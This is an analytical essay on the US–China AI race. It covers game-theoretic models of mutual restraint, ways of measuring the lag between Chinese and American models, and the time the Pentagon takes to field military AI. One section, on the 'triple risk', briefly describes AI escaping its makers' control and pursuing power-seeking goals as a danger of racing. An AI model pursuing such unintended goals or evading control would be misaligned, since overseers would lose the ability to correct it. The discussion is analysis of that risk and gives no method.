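Competition can be dangerous even if it is not an arms race. Scharre tests military AI against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Defence budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. The United States and China are arguably comparable enough, but their spending on military AI was far too small to meet the definition. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 percent of the total.

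That figure is six years old, and AI spending is hard to count because much of it is part of other programmes. In any case, the definition doesn't determine whether a country should race. Griffin, the former under secretary of defense, for example, took the absence of an AI arms race as a reason to spend more.

Scharre thinks the competition is better described as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make another less secure and provoke a response. He cites a caveat from the political scientist Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure is not always bad, since it may deter the rival from attacking, and that competing can be rational even if the rival arms in response. The problem arises when both sides end up worse off, as they did with poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed the gas partly because it feared what France was developing. Soldiers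 on both sides suffered horribly, and neither army gained much.

Scharre worries most about speed in military AI. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what America would do if its enemies let machines make decisions and the machines made them faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more to keep up, until battles moved too fast for anyone to stop them. Stock exchanges have had a mild form of this problem, with automated trading contributing to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a war.

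He also expects states to skip tests if they feel they are in a race. This can happen even without a race. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 American servicemembers.

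### When restraint is stable

A simple game shows when two states could avoid a race. States A and B each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who apply them to a race for AGI. Each cell lists A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better, and their ranking matters more than their size.

People who favour racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind:

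| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each side should race whatever the other does. They end up with 2 each, although both could have had 3. An agreement to hold back would not survive, because each side would gain by breaking it.

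The other possibility is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, while each could catch a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now if B holds back, A does better by holding back as well. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement, so restraint is stable. But if B races, A is still better off racing, so a race is stable too. Which outcome they get depends on what each expects the other to do.

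Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the first table to the second in three steps. They first cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. This makes the race worse but changes nobody's choice, since 1 is still more than 0. They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Racing alone is now only as good as mutual restraint, but a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Only then does a government do better by holding back when its rival does too.

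Describing how terrible a race would be therefore doesn't show that restraint would hold. Supporters of restraint must also show that a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. That depends partly on the first objection, because the less a lead is worth, the less tempting it is to race alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that even a state that raced alone could lose control of its AI, provoke an attack, or give the few people running the system enough power to overthrow their own government.

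The tables can also be used to estimate how much trust is necessary. Let *t* be the chance, in A's view, that B will hold back. In the stag hunt above, holding back is worth 5*t* to A and racing is worth 3*t* + 1 × (1 − *t*), so A should hold back if *t* is greater than one in three. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2 and a mutual race 1, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. They conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should race however much it trusts B.

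Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to confirm a state's compliance often reveal enough to threaten its security. A superintelligence project might be an exception, since it would probably need enormous data centres that satellites can spot. For AI in general, Katzke and Futerman think arms control is unlikely to work, because civilian and military systems look nearly the same and are widely used. Their hopeful conclusion therefore applies mainly to superintelligence, which does not yet exist, and much less to current systems such as drones and chatbots.

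People can also assign different payoffs to the same technology. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, includes a negotiation over autonomous weapons. The negotiation is a prisoner's dilemma because a state that builds the weapons while its rival keeps to a limit gains "a decisive edge in the air". If that edge lasted only until the rival copied the drones, the negotiation might be a stag hunt.

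Both sides might even prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs. In each round, two players who both cut corners earn 2 points each, and two careful players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, careful players can expect 59 points each and reckless ones 68 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that the accumulated risk ruins them. Both players therefore do better if both are reckless than if both are careful, as long as *r* is below about 13 percent. A government that thinks the risk is well below that has no reason to want a treaty, however much it trusts its rival. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment suggests that he sees it roughly this way.

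### Talking a race into existence

If the game is a stag hunt, talk alone could start a race. When American officials announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese officials have reason to lower their estimate of *t*, the chance that the other side will hold back. Once *t* falls below the threshold, they should race too, even though the payoffs have not changed. American officials can then point to China's efforts as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

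Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger charge in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". As Rendall and colleagues quote him, the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Some of the people involved probably believe what they say.

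Whether Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China depends on the evidence. The general mechanism is plausible, but it has limits. If the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, race talk would do little harm, because both would race anyway. Governments also look at what their rivals do, so a Chinese planner who heard only friendly words from Washington would still notice the data centres and the limits on chip exports.

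### Overtaken, at war or out of control

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers into a "triple risk". The first is that the United States could start a race to superintelligence and lose it. If China is not yet making an all-out effort, provoking one could reduce America's chance of being first. In the inequality at the start of this section, *p* could then be lower than *q*, and racing would make no sense even if it had no other downside.

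The second risk is war. A race would speed up the automation of warfare, leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and perhaps tempt a state to hand over decisions about nuclear launches. Such a handover is plausible, since the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as Dead Hand. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its networks. Because AI is hard to count, both sides might expect to win. A state that expected to fall hopelessly behind might also launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

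Rendall and colleagues are fairly cautious about how likely a preventive attack is. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing the other's data centres when both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

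The third risk is that nobody controls the result, because an AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend. A race would leave less time and fewer people to prevent this. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Even if most developers were careful, the least cautious one might determine the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Their estimates are opinions about something no one has observed at full scale, and they could be too high or too low.

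Unlike the other dangers, this one threatens even the state that wins the race. It could also deprive the winner of the advantage it sought because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its AI. The rapid self-improvement that might create a large lead would also make control harder.

Aschenbrenner answered that a healthy lead would give the United States time to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes too much. For his plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or have its government overthrown by the United States without intolerable harm. Aschenbrenner also fears that a foreign dictatorship could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent, but an American monopoly might give a would-be dictator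 at home the same opportunity.

### If only one side holds back

The obvious reply is that a rival may exploit restraint. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that if the United States alone stopped work on superintelligence, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Suppose that in the stag hunt, holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, because the loser never recovers. Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both, but A should now hold back only if it is at least 85 percent sure that B will too. Few governments have trusted a rival that much without inspections.

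Some support for this reply comes from people who want a moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a state that races. In the model, both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. But when the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, a race is the only stable outcome. In other cases the leader pauses out of caution and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. If American companies are only months ahead, the United States may be close to the situation in which both states race, and would have reason to fear being overtaken if it paused.

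In the same model, restraint becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper and two others discussed above, so their agreement should not be counted as agreement among three independent teams. Less formal evidence points to the same difficulty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, found that states raced each other through their companies in most of their simulation games.

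Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no one can be certain a rival will race regardless, and that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They do not say what a state should do if it were certain. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much depends on whether restraint has this effect. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build it, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it regards as equally disastrous. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it. But if American restraint, backed by an agreement, cut the chance that China would go ahead from 20 percent to 5, holding back would be safer.

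Countries can also show restraint without stopping AI development. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing ways to keep AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Such sharing is harder to exploit than a pause, but a method that makes an AI more obedient could also make it more useful as a weapon.

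### Where the four arguments part

The two arguments for racing and the two against it rest partly on different values, such as how much a person fears a foreign dictatorship compared with an uncontrolled machine. Much of the disagreement, however, is about facts:

1. How large is the lead between American and Chinese models? The smaller it is, the greater are both the temptation to race and the danger of pausing alone.
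2. How long does it take to turn a model into something trained forces use? Supporters of the adoption argument regard this as the real contest, while Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove most of the delay.
3. How quickly did rivals catch up in earlier weapons competitions? Quick catching up would support the view that a lead is worth little, unless a war came first.
4. Does a lead in AI grow or fade? Only the breakthrough argument needs a lead that rivals cannot close in time.
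5. Could an AI lead overcome a rival that has nuclear weapons? If it could not, a decisive strategic advantage over China would be out of reach, though smaller advantages would not.
6. Is China racing, and would it hold back if the United States did? The case for mutual restraint depends on the second half of this question more than the first.
7. How much does speed cost in reliability and control? Hegseth thinks that delay is the greater danger, and critics of racing think that haste is.

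## How the lead between AI models is measured

A claim that China is six months behind in AI usually means that the best Chinese model today scores about as well as the best American model did six months ago. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a late 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, puts the lag at six and a half months by this measure. The measure describes the past and covers only tested abilities. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months, but they compare different models on different tasks, so two can disagree without either being wrong.

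### Counting back to a matching score

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch gives 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), and scores every other model relative to those two.

Epoch AI measures China's lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model available and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. It did this for every day from 2023 to about the end of 2025 and found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4.

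China's measured lag behind the United States depends on the date of measurement. In scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, has about 152 points. Google had passed that level with Gemini 3 Pro five months earlier, so China was five months behind. Without a better Chinese model, the lag would grow by a day every day and reach six months in mid-May. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. This did not change the lag, because the lag is counted from the date an American model first passed 152, regardless of how far American scores have risen since.

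Scores also change when Epoch revises the index, as it did again in November 2026. GPT-5.2 has 152.0 points in one edition and 153.7 in a later one. A lead calculated from scores in different editions can easily be wrong by a month or more.

### Turning points into months

Someone who knows only the scores can estimate the lag with a simple division:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains in a year

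If the frontier rises 15 points a year and a rival is 5 points behind, the lag is 12 × 5 ÷ 15 = 4 months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained close to that, about 14 points a year, since September 2024. It also found that progress became almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a 5-point gap would have meant a lag of nearly eight months before then. A rival's lag in months can therefore halve while its gap in points stays the same.

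A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. Some researchers rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, a rival four months behind can complete tasks only half as long as the leader's, for example 8 hours instead of 16. If the rival were seven months behind, the leader's tasks would be more than three times as long.

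Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, so a difference of 39 points means that people would prefer Claude's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no model's chance of winning would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent.

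War on the Rocks nevertheless used the fall in this percentage, from 17 in 2023 to 2.7, as evidence that the United States was losing a lead its armed forces rely on. Website visitors' preferences are weak evidence for that. Other percentages come from other tests. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. Converting any of these figures into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score on the same test is rising.

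### Open models and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This gap is different from the one between Chinese and American models, though people often treat the two as the same. For instance, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) starts from Mozilla's estimate that open models were three to six months behind, then discusses how far Chinese models might fall back.

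Comparisons of open with closed models and of Chinese with American models overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But OpenAI and Google also publish open models, and Alibaba keeps its Qwen3-Max closed. If an American company released the best open model, open models would lag closed ones by less, but China's lag behind the United States would stay the same.

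Epoch's figure of four months also depends on a generous rule. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of its data. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which would be about seven months at 14 points a year.

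### What official tests found

The US Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and

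chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

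The choice of tests made a large difference. In DeepSeek's published results, its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On a mathematics competition in CAISI's suite, it scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100. But on PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI has never published, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, so results on unpublished ones deserve more weight. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones where DeepSeek did worst.

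*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, found that on tests of hacking skills, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on long attacks against a simulated company network. UK AISI warns that the results apply only to cyber capabilities.

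Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out the same month, and estimates of its abilities varied widely. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, said that it practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model. Businessweek's own trial had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, but most got full marks for making it work, so that score couldn't show which model was ahead. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained the most dangerous kind of access, the ability to run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none.

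Both findings may be accurate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained its model on Claude's answers, which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. Whatever the cause, a country's models can be almost level with a rival's at building websites and far behind at breaking into browsers, and an average of the two would not show how large the gap is in either.

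| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, general abilities | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, general abilities | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
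| Epoch, as reported by Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware says the lag could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad and American companies get better at preventing distillation. It also cites the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its methods and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so comparing this gap with earlier ones would be misleading.

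### Why a lag is not a forecast

The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another. That is what most people want to know, but counting back to a matching score doesn't reveal it. 80,000 Hours makes the leap when it tells listeners to expect whatever worries them about the best American AI to arrive from China about six months later. This would follow only if China covered the next stretch as fast as the United States did. For the future, the formula is

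time to reach the leader's present level = gap in points ÷ rival's own rate of progress

Suppose the leader has 150 points and its rival 145, and the leader was at 145 four months ago. The rival will reach 150 in four months if it gains 15 points a year, but will need a year if a chip shortage limits it to 5 points a year.

A sudden jump by the leader widens the difference between the rival's lag and the time the rival needs to catch up. If the leader released a new model tomorrow and went from 150 to 160, the lag would still be four months, because the date the leader passed the rival's score of 145 wouldn't change. But the gap would now be 15 points, and even at 15 points a year the rival would need a year to close it.

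UK AISI reports that in April 2026 two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months by matching Chinese models with American ones from before those jumps, and it says the result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat them. Three months after the jumps, Kimi K3 was still far behind.

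Epoch's scores also give a rough measure of how long Chinese developers have taken to catch up with specific OpenAI models. They took 14 months to surpass GPT-4. OpenAI's next milestones were o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than o3 nine months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 after eight and a half months. These times are getting shorter, but three cases are too few to reveal a trend, and all three are longer than the average lag of seven months. Rivals in earlier weapons competitions took anywhere from months to decades to catch up.

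### Chips, papers and experts

Another approach is to estimate the lead from the resources used to build AI. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, twice the lead it observed. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. Distillation may explain most of it, but clever engineering could also contribute, since DeepSeek is known for getting more out of fewer chips.

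Computing power measures what a country could build if it used its chips well, and comparisons often mix figures for companies, sites and countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu together. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The first figure compares companies and the second compares sites, so neither gives the ratio between the United States and China. A count of the chips inside China would also miss those that Chinese companies rent elsewhere in Asia.

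Counts of papers and patents make China look much stronger. Caixin Global reported that China produced 41 percent of the top AI papers, and Heffernan puts its share of AI patents at around 74 percent. But a patent may cover something no one uses, and researchers can publish many papers without building the best model. Counts of notable models favour the United States, 50 to China's 30, but give a breakthrough and a modest improvement equal weight. Qian makes a similar point about electricity in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't make up for a shortage of chips.

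Experts can consider things that tests leave out, including secret information, but outsiders can't check how they reached their conclusions. Like Chhabra, David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months. They may have reached that figure independently, or both may have read the same benchmarks. Experts are even vaguer about how large a lead needs to be. When people in Washington told Qian that the country needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, she asked how big it had to be, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

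### Secret models and military tasks

All these methods miss models that nobody outside the developer has tested. Epoch says American companies sometimes keep their most capable models private for safety or business reasons, so the true lead may be larger than its index shows. China has private models too, and Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the gap might therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons show.

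The tested version of a model may differ from the one on sale. UK AISI and CAISI tested American models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping hackers. This was sensible, since an armed force might well get a model without those safeguards, but an ordinary customer would find a smaller difference between Kimi K3 and its American rivals.

The tasks are a bigger problem. The simulated company network that UK AISI uses was built with a way in, has no defenders, and carries no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, but a real military network would be harder for every model, and the lag there could be longer or shorter. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that military AI has to cope with incomplete data, deception and damaged communications. The benchmarks behind the published lags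 mostly test mathematics, science, programming and hacking, so a model that is eight months behind on them could be years behind at finding a camouflaged tank, or not behind at all.

### Who gains from the answer

Many of the people who estimate the lead have something to gain from the result. American AI companies want customers and investors to believe they are ahead, but they also want the US government to worry about losing the lead. Anthropic argues that if the United States tightened its chip controls and stopped distillation, it might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Those policies would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. El Financiero notes that American companies' warnings about China came as Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar stock market valuations.

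The Institute for Progress, which calculated the 13-month figure, also campaigns on the issue and recommends stronger chip controls to extend the American lead. CAISI is part of an agency whose work includes advancing "American leadership in AI". On the Chinese side, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

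An estimate from an interested party can still be accurate, and others can check it if the method is published. Estimates that go against the party's own interest are especially useful. DeepSeek benefits from seeming close to the frontier, but when it released V4 it acknowledged a lag of three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief, which is more than the two months its own test results implied. For this model at least, the lag is probably no less than three months, and CAISI's estimate of eight months is more likely to be too high than too low.

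## How long it takes to turn a model into a fielded capability

A lead of four to nine months in models is short compared with the time the American armed forces usually take to field a major weapon. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, puts the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years. That average comes from expensive programmes such as ships and aircraft, whereas the Department of War has put chatbots on its staff's computers in well under a year. Most military AI takes somewhere between these two times to field.

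### Estimating a lead time

The simplest way to estimate the time is to look up how long earlier programmes took. The 12-year average is probably too low even for the programmes it covers, because some of them have postponed important milestones without changing their delivery dates, and GAO expects the average to rise. The average is probably far too high for software.

Engineers also use technology readiness levels, a NASA scale that runs from 1, when the basic principle has been observed, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real operations. At level 7, a prototype works in the conditions where it will be used. The levels have no fixed durations, but programmes that start with immature technology tend to run late. The Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and early fielding is supposed to take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology,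 and GAO found that some ended without producing anything troops could use. AI is hard to place on the scale, since the same model might be at level 9 for drafting letters and level 4 for finding targets.

Planners can also build a schedule from the individual steps. Suppose a unit needs five months to collect data and three to set up secure servers, and can do both at once. Testing then takes four months and training two:

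lead time = 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 months

Setting up the servers in one month instead of three would save no time, because the unit would still be waiting for the data. Such schedules also tend to be optimistic. If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 41 percent.

Planners can estimate how long a new system will take to field from how long a similar one took. This is often the best method for AI, but the estimate depends heavily on which system they choose. For example, a planner who compares a drone swarm with an office chatbot will expect the swarm far too soon.

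### From the laboratory to the unit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the example of a model that recognises enemy submarines to explain why data takes so long. Somebody has to gather many images of different submarines and label them. Navies do not post such images online, so a company with a better general model has little advantage at this stage. Even data that the armed forces already own can be hard to get. In May 2021 the Pentagon told its branches to keep catalogues of their data. In January 2026 Hegseth was still telling them to deliver the catalogues, this time within 30 days. The order came in a strategy that Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts as the third of its kind in four years.

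The model then needs secure computers to run on. Much military work happens on classified networks with no access to the open internet. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, compared these networks to "a barren wasteland". TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches* recounts that her command got a language model running on such a network in about a month in early 2024, but had to learn by trial and error what the model was good for. An earlier attempt to use AI to summarise meetings had failed because different readers cared about different things. The new model proved useful for writing code, where mistakes are easy to notice, and for helping staff decide which documents they could disclose.

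Before anyone can use the software, an official has to sign an authorisation to operate, which accepts the security risk of running it on a particular network. Hegseth wants offices to recognise one another's authorisations so that suppliers don't have to start again each time. Testers must also find out whether the system helps troops under realistic conditions. A system that recommends targets needs far more of this testing than an office chatbot, which may need little.

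Older equipment causes further delay. A vehicle's computer may be unable to accept advice from an outside program, and only the original manufacturer may know how to add that ability. Doctrine, an armed force's accepted way of fighting, must also change. Officers must decide who may act on a model's recommendation and how much checking it needs, and then units must practise. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that troops need to recognise when they should not leave a decision to a machine.

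Many systems must also keep working after the enemy has jammed their radio links, so they cannot rely on a frontier model running on racks of chips in a data centre. A small drone has room only for a much smaller model. Its performance then depends on how well engineers can shrink a model, so a country's lead in the largest models may be a poor guide to what its drones can do.

### Maven and Replicator

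How long Project Maven took to field depends on which use counts as fielding. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and eight months later, in December, analysts in the Middle East were using its first algorithms. Central Command greatly increased its use of such tools only after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that they helped to identify targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, almost seven years after the project began.

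By 2026 Central Command was using Claude in combat through the Maven Smart System. Maven already had users, data feeds and approvals, so fielding Claude did not take another seven years. The first model on a platform can take much longer to field than later ones, so an armed force that has built such a platform could field its next model quickly even if its past models took years to field.

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Replicator initiative would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 the armed forces had received hundreds. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the drones were unreliable or slow to manufacture, and that officials had struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers.

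Replicator missed its target badly, but it was still much faster than the average major weapon programme. The Pentagon is now trying again with cheaper drones. In September 2026 it announced plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of a competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Fielding them also requires units to learn to use them together.

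### The deadlines of January 2026

Hegseth set two deadlines in the Department of War memorandum that can be checked against what happened. He ordered the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to enter service within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also named seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration with its intended users.

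ChatGPT is the best-documented case for the first deadline. The Pentagon agreed in February to add it to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and in June OpenAI's Mohammed Husain expected to announce the launch in early July (Edwards, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*, 2026). It went live on 31 August, more than six months after the agreement. Models for the platform need security testing involving two agencies, according to a former official cited in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

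This doesn't prove that the department missed its target, because the 30 days start when a model is released, not when the department reaches an agreement with its maker. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* doesn't name the version of the model in the new service. If it was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, the department took 130 days to add it. A more recent version would have taken less time. A fairer test will be how soon the department adds the next model from a supplier it has already approved.

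The evidence on the seven projects is mixed. GenAI.mil had opened a month before Hegseth signed the memorandum. The department scheduled a demonstration of autonomous systems in Florida for 22 to 26 June as part of Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways of fighting with AI. Jamison (2026) reported in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that 25 companies would take part, some only as observers.

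The department unveiled Agent Network on 25 June. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, its AI agents are supposed to analyse operational data and recommend courses of action to commanders. The department launched the project on time but had not yet fielded it, and Edwards (2026) noted in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that testing and operational evaluation were still to come. There seems to be no full public account of all seven demonstrations, so we cannot tell how many met the deadline. Even a successful demonstration would show only that a prototype worked, and fielding time starts at roughly that point.

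### Ten projects under audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on military AI projects published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of them. Some projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment.

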